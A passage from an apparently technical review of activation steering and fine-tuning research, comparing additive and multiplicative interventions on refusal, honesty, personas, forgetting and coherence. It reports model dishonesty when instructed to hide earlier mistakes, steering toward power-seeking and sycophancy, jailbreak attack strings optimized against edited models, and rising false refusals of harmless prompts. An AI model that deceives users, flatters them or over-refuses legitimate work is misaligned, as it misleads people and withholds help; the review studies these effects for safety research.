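At the highest strength, a 20% increase in length cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8 and hardly changed how well the steering worked. However, the model was still badly damaged, with 84 times its normal perplexity, and steering improved the target behavior by only 4.8 percentage points, compared with 7.3 points at γ = 0.5. At a moderate strength of 0.3, the extra length made almost no difference.

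Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a fixed length leaves too little room for other information once the concept takes up most of it. In the example, rotation reduces the first number from 4 to 3, while addition leaves it at 4. But all three results point in the same direction, so the next component receives the same input. The difference must arise later, because the outputs of later layers change the direction of a longer stream less. A longer stream may help because it limits how much the later layers, which are receiving unusual input, can disrupt the model.

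These results are evidence against strict length preservation, at least for strong steering. They also show a problem with ordinary addition, which is that a fixed vector turns long activations less than short ones, so it can steer one token strongly and another hardly at all, even when both are in the same layer and start at the same angle.

Restoring activations to their original length after ordinary addition made little difference, so the change in length isn't the whole explanation. Rotation by a fixed angle also preserves length, yet it raised perplexity far more than addition with restored length, possibly because adding a fixed vector barely turns very long activations, such as those of the first token in Llama and Qwen models, whereas fixed rotation turns them as much as any other.

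In another test, the researchers kept the length and the concept score fixed and rotated only the rest of the activation. A rotation of 0.2 radians (about 11°) raised perplexity by 22% to 23% on average. The increase was 32% to 43% when they rotated the activation toward directions in which activations vary a lot. Shifts in these directions are less unusual by Mahalanobis distance, but the directions may also carry the information that the model depends on most. An intervention can therefore do considerable damage without producing a very unusual activation, though this comparison covers only a few directions.

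Vu and Nguyen found much less damage from rotation. They tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on six small benchmarks, rotating the activations through a full circle in 10° steps. Accuracy mostly stayed near the unsteered level and sometimes exceeded it. The main exception was Qwen 2.5 3B, which did worse between 160° and 280°. But each benchmark had only 100 questions, so a drop of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

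Vu and Nguyen's method also changes less of the activation, because it rotates only the part in a chosen plane. If an activation has length 10 and that part has length 3, the cosine with the refusal direction can't exceed 0.3, whereas Aparin and Gaintseva raised it as high as 0.7. Vu and Nguyen's main experiments also rotated only activations that already pointed somewhat toward refusal. When they rotated all activations, models with 7 billion parameters or more still wrote coherent text, but the two 3-billion-parameter models often didn't. One of them scattered refusal phrases in several languages through answers to English prompts. Applying the same rotation to only some activations thus prevented much of the damage.

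### Attention diverted from relevant words

An added vector can also damage a model's abilities by changing how much attention the model gives each token. An attention head calculates this attention from a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token it can attend to. The attention logit for a token is the dot product of the query and that token's key, divided by a constant. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) studied steering vectors added to the queries.

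Steering adds λ(r · k)/√d to a token's attention logit, where r is the steering vector, λ is its strength, k is the token's key, and d is the number of entries in each vector. Adding to a logit multiplies the token's attention weight, so this additive method works by rescaling attention. The amount added depends on the key, so some tokens gain attention at the expense of others. Adding the same amount to every logit would leave each token's share of attention unchanged.

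Suppose a math problem states the price of a pizza, and an attention head gives the price 80% of its attention. If steering adds 2 to the logits of all the other tokens, their combined weight grows from 0.2 to 0.2 × e² = 1.48, and the price's share falls to 0.8/2.28, or 35%. When Luo and colleagues steered a model toward seeking power, it wrote that the problem didn't give the price of the pizza.

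In their tests, fewer than 30 of about 250 tokens typically received 80% of a head's attention. Steering often moved attention from these focus tokens to the rest, and stronger steering moved more of it. These vectors act only through attention, so removing every part of the steering vector that changes attention would prevent this shift but also eliminate the steering effect. Removing directions that account for just 20% of the variation in the keys already eliminated most of that effect.

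Luo and colleagues therefore remove only the part that moves attention from focus tokens to other tokens. Their method, called key-orthogonal projection, works as follows:

1. Run the model on ordinary tasks and find each head's focus tokens.
2. Subtract the keys of other tokens from the keys of focus tokens, and find the main directions of these differences.
3. Remove those directions from the steering vector in the 20% of heads where it would divert attention most.

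If the keys of focus tokens differ from those of other tokens mainly in their first entry, the method changes a steering vector of (3, 2) to (0, 2). The changed vector can still shift attention from one focus token to another.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. A language model rated power-seeking from 1 to 4, and the last column averages accuracy on tests of instruction-following, science, common sense and mathematics:

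| Method | Power-seeking | Truthfulness | Average ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 46.1 | 59.6 |
| Vector added to the residual stream | 2.49 | 76.8 | 20.3 |
| Vector added to queries | 2.55 | 66.1 | 26.6 |
| Vector added to queries, with projection | 2.51 | 65.9 | 55.5 |
| Rotation, as in Vu and Nguyen | 2.13 | 56.9 | 49.7 |

The projection kept more than 95% of the steering score and cut the loss of ability from 33 points to about 4. The projected vectors still kept at least 94% of the effect on each of the four behaviors tested when the steering score was measured from the unsteered model's level, which is a stricter test. The losses without projection look so severe partly because the researchers chose whatever strength steered best, regardless of how much ability the model lost. Rotation did less damage than the unprojected vectors but also steered less.

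The projection helped with long texts too. With 16,000 tokens of context, the unsteered model found a hidden piece of information 97.8% of the time. Steering reduced this to 72.6% without projection and 88.2% with it.

All the steering methods in this table except rotation add vectors, so adding versus scaling can't explain the large differences between them. Much of the damage came from one removable part of the vector. It isn't clear whether the same is true of vectors added to the residual stream, which also change keys, the information that heads copy and the input to MLPs. *What Drives Representation Steering?* found that the effect of refusal vectors added there hardly depends on changes in attention weights. If those changes cause much of the damage, an engineer could reduce it by holding the weights at their unsteered values, with little loss of steering. Scaling a head's output doesn't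 change that head's attention weights, but it can change attention in later layers.

### Three heads that control style

Where a model is steered can matter as much as the direction it is steered in. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for where six personas, including "evil", "humorous" and "passionate", arise in a model. They compared a model's activations under instructions to adopt a persona with its activations under neutral instructions. In both Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the difference changed direction sharply after one attention layer and then stayed about the same. Three heads in that layer contributed most to the difference for every persona, and the researchers call them style modulation heads.

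They then added persona vectors at several places and had a language model rate the answers for persona and coherence, each from 0 to 100. They compared the places by the average persona score available while coherence stayed at 80 or higher. For the humorous persona in Qwen, this score was 17.8 when they steered the residual stream after the MLP, 28.9 when they steered the output of the whole attention layer, and 60.7 when they steered only the three heads. Also steering heads that normally write in the opposite direction reduced the score to 41.1.

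Steering the three heads gave the best score in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. The three exceptions on Llama were tests that strengthened evil, excessive agreeableness or hallucination. For hallucination, steering the residual stream after the attention step scored 56.3, compared with 38.5 for the three heads. Larger models may be harder to steer through a few heads, since the researchers found style heads in several layers of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

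All these experiments used addition, so the improvement came from the location. Location can also confound comparisons with scaling, because engineers often scale selected heads or neurons but add vectors to the residual stream. Chu and colleagues, for example, scaled components chosen for their role in refusal. If their method does less damage than an ordinary steering vector, this may be because it changes a few relevant components, and adding a vector at those components might work just as well.

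Izawa and colleagues also tested one multiplicative intervention. They instructed Qwen to adopt a persona and then set the gain of the style heads to 0. The persona weakened sharply, while coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. Removing random heads had no such effect. They didn't compare zeroing the style heads with subtracting a vector from those heads until the persona weakened equally. The result therefore shows that scaling the right heads can work well, but not that it works better than addition.

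Their measurements also suggest that benchmark accuracy, a common test for damage, can miss it. Even when steering had made the text incoherent, MMLU scores stayed within 0.5% of normal for every persona except hallucination. Perplexity did not reliably measure coherence either, and a test of instruction-following missed the early stages of the collapse. The researchers steered only while the model was writing its answer, and a multiple-choice answer may be too short for errors to build up. A method that scales existing signals or adds new ones could therefore preserve benchmark accuracy and still make longer answers incoherent.

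## Training that rescales weights and training that adds to them

Engineers often train a finished language model further on new material, such as medical papers, so that it handles that material better. This can weaken the model's earlier abilities, which researchers call forgetting. Like steering, further training can either rescale what is already in the model or add something new, and the two methods may cause different amounts of forgetting.

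The best-known additive method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

W_new = W + BA

If W has 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, B can be a single column and A a single row. Training then adjusts 2,560 numbers instead of 1.6 million. This is rank-1 LoRA, which can change the matrix's output in only one direction, while rank 8 allows eight.

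Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, propose a multiplicative alternative called GAIN:

W_new = SW

S is a diagonal matrix, so it multiplies each row of W by its own factor. Training changes only these factors, which all start at 1. Yao and colleagues apply GAIN to the matrix that converts the attention heads' output into a vector for the residual stream. They write vectors as rows, so if z is the heads' output, the layer adds zW to the residual stream. Each entry of z multiplies one row of W, so GAIN scales what that entry adds. A larger version, GAIN-FFN, also gives every MLP neuron a factor. In GPT-2 Large, GAIN trains 46,080 factors and GAIN-FFN trains 230,400.

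Once training is over, an engineer can fold the gains into the weights, as Glass and colleagues did with an amplified direction, because

(zS)W = z(SW)

An engineer can scale the signals while the model runs or store the same gains in the weight matrix W. The engineer can also merge LoRA's update BA into W, since W + BA is a single matrix of the same size.

### Eight collections in sequence

Yao and colleagues trained five models on eight text collections, one after another, with 200,000 tokens from each. The collections included medical abstracts, Wikipedia articles, financial text and fiction. After the last one, the researchers measured perplexity on the seven earlier collections and compared it with that of the original, untrained-on model:

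| Model | GAIN-FFN | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) | 12.9% lower | 17.9% higher |
| Mistral 7B | 7.0% lower | 28.0% higher |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.6% lower | 36.1% higher |
| Llama 2 13B | 8.8% lower | 24.0% higher |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.1% lower | 19.5% higher |

The models had already trained on these collections, so the middle column mostly shows how much of the improvement remained. In GPT-2 Large, GAIN-FFN lowered perplexity on each collection by an average of 17.9% right after training on it. LoRA initially lowered it more, by an average of 21.4%, but then lost all of that improvement. On medical abstracts, for example, LoRA's perplexity was 9.8% below the original level after the first round and 22.6% above it after the eighth.

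Some of GAIN-FFN's benefit carries over from one collection to another. When the researchers trained separate models on five collections, 20% to 40% of the variation in the gains was shared by all five. Removing this shared part halved the benefit to other collections. Yao and colleagues suspect that the shared part corrects a general imbalance left by the original training.

GAIN-FFN also preserved other abilities better than LoRA. After Mistral was trained on seven collections, its average accuracy on seven benchmarks was unchanged with GAIN-FFN but fell 6.5 percentage points with LoRA.

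The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, accounts for part of this gap. Yao and colleagues used 0.001 for both methods in all five models. In a separate test on medical abstracts alone, LoRA at this rate worsened perplexity on those abstracts by 5.4% in Mistral and 8.3% in Llama 2 70B. At 0.0003, it improved perplexity by 3.7% and 4.1%, more than GAIN did, and did not reduce performance on LAMBADA, a collection of story passages. The larger models' LoRA results therefore come from a learning rate at which LoRA failed even at its main task.

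The comparison is fairer in GPT-2 Large, where the researchers varied the learning rate:

| Method and learning rate | Perplexity right after training on a collection | Perplexity on earlier collections at the end |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN-FFN, 0.001 | 17.9% lower | 12.9% lower |
| GAIN-FFN, 0.003 | 21.9% lower | 6.7% lower |
| GAIN-FFN, 0.01 | 22.5% lower | 13.5% higher |
| LoRA, 0.0003 | 17.6% lower | 7.2% higher |
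| LoRA, 0.001 | 21.4% lower | 17.9% higher |

GAIN-FFN forgot much less than LoRA even when both learned about equally well. The number of trained parameters doesn't explain this, because LoRA of rank 2, with 184,320 parameters, still raised perplexity on earlier collections by 14.5%. The location of the changes doesn't explain it either. GAIN-FFN changes the MLPs and LoRA didn't, but plain GAIN changes the same matrix as LoRA. At a learning rate of 0.003, plain GAIN lowered perplexity by an average of 15% right after training and left perplexity on the earlier collections 11.4% lower than at the start.

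(IA)³, a third multiplicative method introduced by Liu and colleagues in 2022, also did well. It scales MLP activations as well as attention keys and values. It improved the earlier collections by 14.2%.

Still, one multiplicative method in the table, GAIN-FFN, causes forgetting at a learning rate of 0.01. Some of its factors became negative, with one reaching −1.33, which reversed signals that later layers relied on.

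An additive method can also avoid forgetting. Yao and colleagues stored 16 sequences from each finished collection and drew on them at every fourth training step, a technique called replay. With replay, LoRA of rank 8 lowered perplexity by 22.4% right after training and left it 13.7% better on earlier collections. GAIN-FFN without replay scored 17.3% and 13.4% in the same test. LoRA with replay thus learned more and preserved about as much, but it required keeping old data. Elastic weight consolidation instead penalizes changes to parameters that mattered for earlier collections. At one setting, LoRA with this penalty scored 21.5% and 5.3%, close to GAIN-FFN at the higher learning rate of 0.003.

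### One collection at equal strength

The advantage of scaling nearly disappears when GPT-2 Large trains on a single collection. The table compares GAIN-FFN at a learning rate of 0.003 with LoRA at 0.001, settings at which the two learned the medical abstracts about equally well:

| Change after training | GAIN-FFN | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on medical abstracts | −8.3% | −7.4% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia articles | +1.0% | +1.1% |
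| Perplexity on LAMBADA | −2.9% | −3.0% |
| Accuracy on ARC-Easy (science questions) | −1.1 points | −1.2 points |
| Accuracy on HellaSwag (everyday situations) | −0.1 points | −0.4 points |
| Accuracy on PIQA (physical common sense) | +0.1 points | −0.1 points |
| Accuracy on WinoGrande (pronouns) | +0.2 points | −0.2 points |

GAIN-FFN learned only very slightly more than LoRA and did only very slightly less damage. (The paper's text says LoRA raised perplexity on LAMBADA, but its table shows a fall.) LoRA did serious damage only at a learning rate of 0.01, where perplexity rose by 10.4% on Wikipedia articles and improved by only 7.7% on the medical abstracts. In a single, moderate round of training, adding to the weights is therefore not much more harmful than scaling them, but the difference becomes large over successive rounds.

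Scaling should work less well on material that requires signals the model doesn't yet produce. To test this, Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a model of English, first on English Wikipedia and then on German Wikipedia. GAIN-FFN lowered perplexity on the German text by 7.4% and LoRA by 10.5%. The researchers suggest that GAIN-FFN could improve on German because the model's original training data contained some stray German. They expect scaling to fall further behind on truly new material, such as a language with an unfamiliar vocabulary. But LoRA interfered more with the language it wasn't training on, raising perplexity on German by 18.1% during the English round, compared with 0.4% for GAIN-FFN.

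### Why LoRA forgets more

Yao and colleagues explain the difference by the span of a matrix, the set of all vectors it can output. With vectors written as rows, these are all the sums of scaled rows of W. Multiplying a row by 2 doesn't change which sums are possible, so GAIN preserves the span. But BA can contain directions that W could never output, and the researchers argue that these disturb everything the model learned before.

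The proposition about GAIN is correct, but it usually rules nothing out. Take a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Any point (a, b) in the plane equals a times the first row plus b − a times the second, so the rows span the whole plane, and LoRA can't leave the plane either. Such a matrix is full-rank, as trained weight matrices normally are. The proposition would distinguish the two methods only if W had directions missing. For example, a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2) can output only multiples of (1, 1), and LoRA could add other directions.

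The training results are also evidence against the explanation, because GAIN-FFN caused forgetting at the highest learning rate even though scaling by nonzero factors preserves the span, including when some factors are negative.

The paper makes a stronger claim as well, that scaling leaves a matrix's singular vectors unchanged. The relevant singular vectors here are the directions in which the matrix writes most strongly, in order of strength. A small example disproves the claim:

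W = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], S = [[1, 0], [0, 2]], SW = [[1, 1], [0, 2]]

The strongest output direction is (0.53, 0.85) for W and (0.23, 0.97) for SW. Doubling the second row turns this direction by 18° toward (0, 1), the direction in which that row writes. The squared cosine of the angle, which measures overlap, is 0.90. It would be 1 if the direction had not changed.

Yao and colleagues measured this overlap in GPT-2 Large after training on all eight collections. They compared the ten strongest output directions of the attention matrix before and after, in five layers. The table also shows the size of the weight change as a share of the size of W:

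| Method | Overlap | Size of weight change | Perplexity on earlier collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN-FFN | 0.91 | 10% | 13.4% lower |
| GAIN | 0.88 | 14% | 9.8% lower |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.53 | 24% | 11.7% higher |
| DoRA, rank 8 | 0.56 | 23% | 14.2% higher |

The overlaps for scaling are about 0.9 instead of 1, so scaling turned the strongest directions, but much less than LoRA did. This measurement is better evidence than the proposition because it could have come out differently. However, LoRA also changed the attention matrix about twice as much as scaling did, which may be part of the reason it turned the directions more. The overlap also isn't an exact guide to forgetting. DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the lengths of the weight vectors separately from their directions, had a slightly higher overlap than LoRA but forgot more.

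LoRA's low rank may matter more than the fact that it adds to the weights. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA often introduces "intruder dimensions", strong new directions unlike those of the original weight matrix W, and that this distinguishes it from full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which also amounts to adding a matrix to W, so addition alone can't explain the intruder dimensions.

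Low-rank training could produce intruders by concentrating a change in a few directions. Suppose W has a strength of 1 in each of 1,280 directions, and training makes a change 24% as large as W. If the change is spread evenly over all the directions, it has a strength of 0.24 in each. If it is concentrated evenly in eight directions, it has a strength of 0.24 × √(1,280/8) in each, or about three times W's original strength in any direction.

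*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* also tested whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting. Shrinking them hardly affected performance on the new task but considerably restored the model's ability to predict its original kind of text. This repair is a multiplication, with a gain below 1 along the intruder dimensions. Intruder dimensions also accumulate. LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning after one task but more after several in a row, which fits Yao and colleagues' contrast between one collection and eight.

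### Rewriting or reweighting a behavior

The goal of training may also affect whether a model keeps its existing directions. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two goals in Llama 3.1 8B. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate sample answers, while reward training makes some answers more likely than others. For reward training, the researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the model sees pairs of answers and learns to favor one answer in each pair. They trained the model to become more or less repetitive (prone to getting stuck in loops) and more or less sycophantic (prone to agreeing with whatever the user believes).

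To see what had changed inside the model, they

1. trained a classifier to find a few dozen MLP neurons whose activity distinguishes answers that show the behavior from answers that don't,
2. found the main directions in which the activity of these neurons varies, enough to cover 90% of the variation, and
3. did the same after training and calculated the overlap between the old directions and the new ones.

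The overlap is again an average of squared cosines, but for neural activity instead of weights. For example, two lines 30° apart have an overlap of 0.75.

| Goal of training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| More repetition | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Less repetition | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| More sycophancy | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Less sycophancy | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Average | 0.745 | 0.939 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning tends to rewrite the geometry behind a behavior, while reward training mostly reweights it. Reweighting leaves the directions in place, but the model's activity moves further along them or they affect the output more strongly. Running DPO after supervised fine-tuning didn't restore the old directions, and the overlap with the original model was only 0.60 to 0.72.

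But the supervised runs used a learning rate 20 times higher and lasted 100 to 600 steps, compared with 60 for DPO. They also changed behavior far more. Supervised training toward and away from sycophancy produced models that scored 0.65 and 0.33 for sycophancy, whereas the two DPO models scored 0.47 and 0.44. For repetition, the DPO model trained to repeat itself more had a slightly lower repetition rate (0.40) than the one trained to repeat itself less (0.43). Training that barely changes a behavior would probably leave that behavior's directions in place, whatever the goal.

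Even the small loss of overlap under DPO may not come from training. After only six steps, the two sycophancy runs had the same overlap, 0.95, and the same probability of a sycophantic answer, although training was pushing them in opposite directions. Some of the missing 0.05 may come from error in estimating the directions.

The evidence for the "reweighting" half of the conclusion is even weaker. Wang and colleagues measured how far activity moved along the old directions and how strongly those directions affected behavior, and DPO usually changed both only modestly. Both kinds of training also updated every weight by addition, so "reweighting" describes a possible result of training that doesn't require multiplicative updates.

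### Scaling the neurons behind repetition

Wang and colleagues also intervened directly, in 23 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, to check that the neurons and directions they had found control repetition. One intervention multiplies the activity a of each chosen neuron:

a′ = (1 + α)a

They varied α from −2 to 2, which gives gains from −1 to 3. The other intervention acts on the directions:

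x′ = x + αUUᵀ(x − μ)

where x is the activity of all the chosen neurons, μ its average and U the set of directions. The paper calls this additive steering, but what it adds is proportional to the current distance from the average. Along the chosen directions, the formula multiplies that distance by 1 + α, so it is a gain whose neutral point is the average instead of zero. Marshall and colleagues recommended measuring refusal from such a neutral point.

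Both interventions worked in all 23 models. Raising α from its lowest setting to its highest increased the repetition rate by an average of 2.9 percentage points when the researchers scaled neurons and 11.9 points when they scaled along the directions. The largest effect was in a small Qwen model, whose repetition rate rose from 32% to 84%. Perplexity typically changed by only about 0.2, so the models weren't repeating themselves merely because they had broken down. In about a third of the models, however, the effect didn't rise steadily with α, and it often leveled off or reversed at the highest setting.

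The gap between 2.9 and 11.9 points is not evidence for or against addition, because both interventions work by scaling. It also doesn't show that the average is a better neutral point than zero, because the same α can produce a much larger change in one method than in the other.

### From trained weights to run-time steering

A model trained with GAIN behaves exactly like the original model with a fixed set of run-time gains, so the results for GAIN apply directly to steering with fixed gains. They show that many small gains, chosen by training, can adapt a model with little harm to its other abilities. In GPT-2 Large at the standard learning rate, GAIN's factors all lay between 0.94 and 1.06. Setting a few heads to 1.5 by hand is a much coarser change and could do more damage.

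LoRA's forgetting is much weaker evidence about steering vectors, because LoRA adds to the weights, not the activations, so its contribution to the output depends on the input. Suppose A picks out the first entry of a head's output, and B multiplies that entry by (0, 3). LoRA then adds (0, 6) if the head's output is (2, 1), but nothing if it is (0, 1). A steering vector of (0, 6) would be added in both cases.

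The trained counterpart of a steering vector is a learned offset, which Yao and colleagues didn't test. Lai and colleagues compared learned offsets with learned factors in attention heads and found that the offsets improved performance on the new task more. That fits GAIN's smaller improvement on new material, but it doesn't show which would cause less forgetting over eight rounds of training.

Forgetting builds up because each round of training starts from weights that the previous round changed. The damage that steering causes is different, because switching off the steering vector or run-time gain restores the original model.

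Low perplexity also doesn't prove that a model has kept its safety training. Yao and colleagues repeated the eight rounds with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions. GAIN-FFN lowered perplexity on earlier collections by 20.6%, whereas LoRA of rank 1 raised it by 11.6%. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a model could predict all eight collections well but no longer refuse harmful requests.

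## Safety tests: refusal, honesty and side effects

Researchers usually test safety by wrapping harmful requests in a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. They then report either the share of responses that are safe or the share that are unsafe, called the attack success rate.

### Amplifying a refusal circuit

Chu and colleagues amplified three kinds of component in six models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They looked for them with 51 pairs of prompts like the "bomb" and "model" pair:

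- Harmful detection heads pay more attention to the word that makes a prompt harmful than to its harmless replacement. If a head gives "bomb" 30% of its attention and "model" 5%, it scores 0.25 on that pair.
- Refusal heads write strongly along the refusal direction while the model answers a harmful prompt.
- Safety neurons are MLP neurons that write strongly along the same direction.

The researchers selected the top 3% of heads on each measure and the top 1% of neurons. In Llama 3 8B, this was about 30 detection heads, 30 refusal heads and 4,600 neurons. They doubled the heads' outputs and multiplied the neurons' outputs by 1.5. They then built the combination that worked best for each model into its weights.

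To check whether the detection heads drive the refusal heads, researchers recorded the detection heads' output on a harmless prompt and inserted it while the model processed the matching harmful one. In five models, this closed 20% to 35% of the gap between the refusal heads' responses to the two prompts. In Llama 3 it closed less than 1%, so the signal probably reaches that model's refusal heads another way.

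With attack strings optimized against the original models, the edits raised the average share of safe responses from 42% to 86%. The researchers then optimized new strings against the edited models, and the share rose only from 43.2% to 69.7%. The smaller improvement is the better guide, because a determined attacker would adapt too. The table shows it for each model, together with false refusals on 1,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful:

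| | Llama 3 | Llama 2 | Mistral | Guanaco | Qwen 2.5 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, original | 77% | 53% | 36% | 10% | 30% | 53% |
| Safe responses, edited | 98% | 87% | 62% | 18% | 70% | 83% |
| False refusals, original | 38.8% | 69.4% | 31.6% | 19.7% | 18.8% | 26.1% |
| False refusals, edited | 45.3% | 64.2% | 48.3% | 26.2% | 28.0% | 35.9% |

(One of the paper's tables gives 89% for the edited Qwen 3, but the reported average of 69.7% matches 83%.)

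False refusals increased in five of the six models, and the average rate rose from 34% to 41%. Mistral's rate rose by almost 17 percentage points, so the paper's description of the increases as modest is hard to accept for that model.

A lower threshold for refusing could explain part of the rise in safe responses. But in the signal detection model, a lower threshold alone would have raised false refusals to about 61% as safe responses rose to 69.7%. The edited models therefore seem to have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, most clearly Llama 2, which improved on both safe responses and false refusals. The calculation is rough because the harmful prompts carried attack strings and the harmless ones didn't, and because a response can count as safe without being a refusal.

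The paper reports an average accuracy loss of 1.7% on four benchmarks, but the accuracies it lists imply a loss of 2.0 percentage points. Qwen 2.5 lost 4.1 points. Perplexity rose by 38% in Qwen 2.5 and by 58% in Llama 2, so the edits disturbed some models more than the average loss of accuracy suggests.

Chu and colleagues also compared scaling with a baseline that adds their refusal direction to the residual stream. Across three of the models, an average of 62% of responses were safe without a defense, 83% with addition and 98% with scaling. Addition had almost no effect in Llama 3 (82%, up from 81%), but in Qwen 3 it did nearly as well as scaling (96% against 100%).

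This is the most direct safety comparison between the two methods so far, but they again changed different parts of the model. Scaling changed dozens of heads and thousands of neurons, in a combination chosen for each model, while the other method added a vector to the residual stream. The comparison also covers only safety, so we don't know which method caused more false refusals or reduced accuracy more for the same protection.

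### Honesty and a threshold

Fixed addition changes every token, including those that need no correction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed addition with two rules that act only on tokens below a threshold. The tests used Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

The honesty test has 112 scenarios. In each, the model's instructions describe a mistake it made earlier, such as missing a security flaw in a program, and tell it to deflect questions about the mistake. A user then asks about it, and an answer that leaves out the mistake counts as dishonest. In a parallel test on compassion, the instructions tell the model to be dismissive toward people in distress.

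The researchers trained a classifier on activations from honest and dishonest responses. The classifier provides a steering direction and a threshold m, the point at which it switches from "dishonest" to "honest". If p is how far a token's activation lies along the direction, the three methods are:

fixed addition: p' = p + c

target rule: p' = s if p < m, otherwise p' = p

mirror rule: p' = p + 2a(m − p) if p < m, otherwise p' = p

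Here c is a constant and s a target on the honest side. Multiplying out the mirror rule gives

p' = (1 − 2a)p + 2am

so below the threshold it combines a gain of 1 − 2a with an offset of 2am. The condition p < m acts as a gate. With a = 1 the gain is −1, which reflects the activation to the other side of the threshold. The honesty experiments used a = 4, a gain of −7, so a token one unit below the threshold ended up seven units above it. The target rule has a gain of 0 and an offset of s, which makes it a clamp with a gate.

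For example, with m = 2, c = 4 and s = 6:

| Original p | Fixed addition | Target rule | Mirror rule, a = 1 | Mirror rule, a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| −3 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 37 |

Both rules leave honest tokens alone and move dishonest ones across the threshold, so neither strengthens honesty that is already there. Multiplying p by a positive gain can't move a token across the threshold when p is negative. Comparing the rules with fixed addition therefore mainly tests whether it helps to intervene selectively.

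A language model scored the responses from 0 to 100 for honesty or compassion, and separately for coherence (in brackets):

| | Llama, honesty | Llama, compassion | Qwen, honesty | Qwen, compassion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good instructions, no steering | 93 (95) | 81 (94) | 94 (95) | 83 (95) |
| Bad instructions, no steering | 24 (94) | 25 (88) | 31 (94) | 20 (91) |
| Bad instructions, fixed addition | 75 (89) | 78 (87) | 80 (93) | 71 (95) |
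| Bad instructions, target rule | 77 (87) | 75 (91) | 66 (92) | 77 (95) |
| Bad instructions, mirror rule | 62 (89) | 71 (95) | 54 (93) | 78 (95) |

The threshold rules did not generally make the models more honest. In Qwen, fixed addition beat the mirror rule by 26 points. These scores come from steering all tokens, including those of the instructions. The choice of tokens mattered more than the choice of rule, at least in Llama. When the researchers steered only the response tokens, Llama's honesty score fell to between 38 and 42 with all three methods.

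The rules differ more in their side effects. Without steering, Llama scores 82.2 on MMLU. With compassion steering, it scored about 75 under fixed addition, 78.3 under the target rule and 82.1 under the mirror rule. With honesty steering, the scores were about 69, 65.8 and 78.9. Herbster and colleagues attribute the target rule's larger drop than fixed addition in the honesty test to its threshold. In Llama, many tokens in ordinary questions lie near or below the honesty threshold, so the rule also steered tokens that had nothing to do with honesty. In Qwen, the same rule lowered the score by only 0.6 points.

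The honesty setting also put the target 36 standard deviations above the average honest response, although this is less extreme for a single token than it sounds, because single tokens vary more than averages over whole responses. A token that wrongly falls below the threshold therefore moves a long way, whereas the mirror rule moves a token just below the threshold only slightly.

In Llama, the mirror rule's smaller loss on MMLU could simply reflect weaker steering, since it also restored less honesty. The compassion test in Qwen doesn't have this problem, because there the mirror rule scored higher than fixed addition and preserved MMLU better. A further test on abusive language points the same way. Fixed addition raised Llama's score for non-abusive answers from 20 to 85, but at that strength a judge preferred its answers to those of the unsteered model only 6% of the time, where 50% would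 mean no loss. The target rule reached 83 and the mirror rule 79, and both stayed near 50%. (The researchers measured abuse and answer quality at slightly different layers.)

In long conversations, all three methods kept Llama honest over 5 turns and compassionate over 10, but fixed addition made it repeat itself most and the mirror rule least. Under fixed addition in the compassion test, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a response grew from about 4% to 18%, and coherence declined.

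Fixed addition also moved activations further from their ordinary range along the steering direction. In the honesty test on Llama, the threshold rules displaced activations about a third as far on average as fixed addition did, and in the compassion test far less still. The measure covers only the steering direction, so an activation could still be unusual in other directions.

The honesty vector also worked outside the scenarios that produced it. On MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs, Llama's honesty score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target rule, 77.1% with fixed addition and 75.5% with the mirror rule. The researchers also steered two players whose role in a game is to deceive the others, and the other side won 95% of games under the target rule, up from 49%. They left fixed addition out of this test because a general loss of ability could also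 have made the deceivers lose.

In another experiment, training Llama on risky financial material made it misbehave in unrelated areas too. The original model's honesty vector raised the retrained model's MASK score from 46.2% to 79.4% under the target rule, so the honesty direction largely survived the training. But correcting honesty repaired only part of the damage. In a broader test, steering reduced the share of misaligned answers from 41% to 24%, compared with none before the harmful training.

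### Activation capping

A rule with a threshold can also keep a model within its normal range instead of pushing it toward a target. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to the character a chatbot plays. They had three models answer questions in 275 roles, such as a ghost or an economist, and as the default assistant. They then subtracted the average activation for the roles from the average for the default assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

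Models can drift along this axis without any attack. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to the assistant end when helping with code but moved away when the user described emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. In Qwen 3 32B, the position after one turn of role-play correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers in the next turn (0.39 to 0.52). But position alone doesn't determine how harmful the answers are, since the angel and demon personas lie about equally far from the assistant and the demon gives more harmful answers.

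Activation capping limits this drift. If p is the position on the axis and τ the limit, then

p' = max(p, τ)

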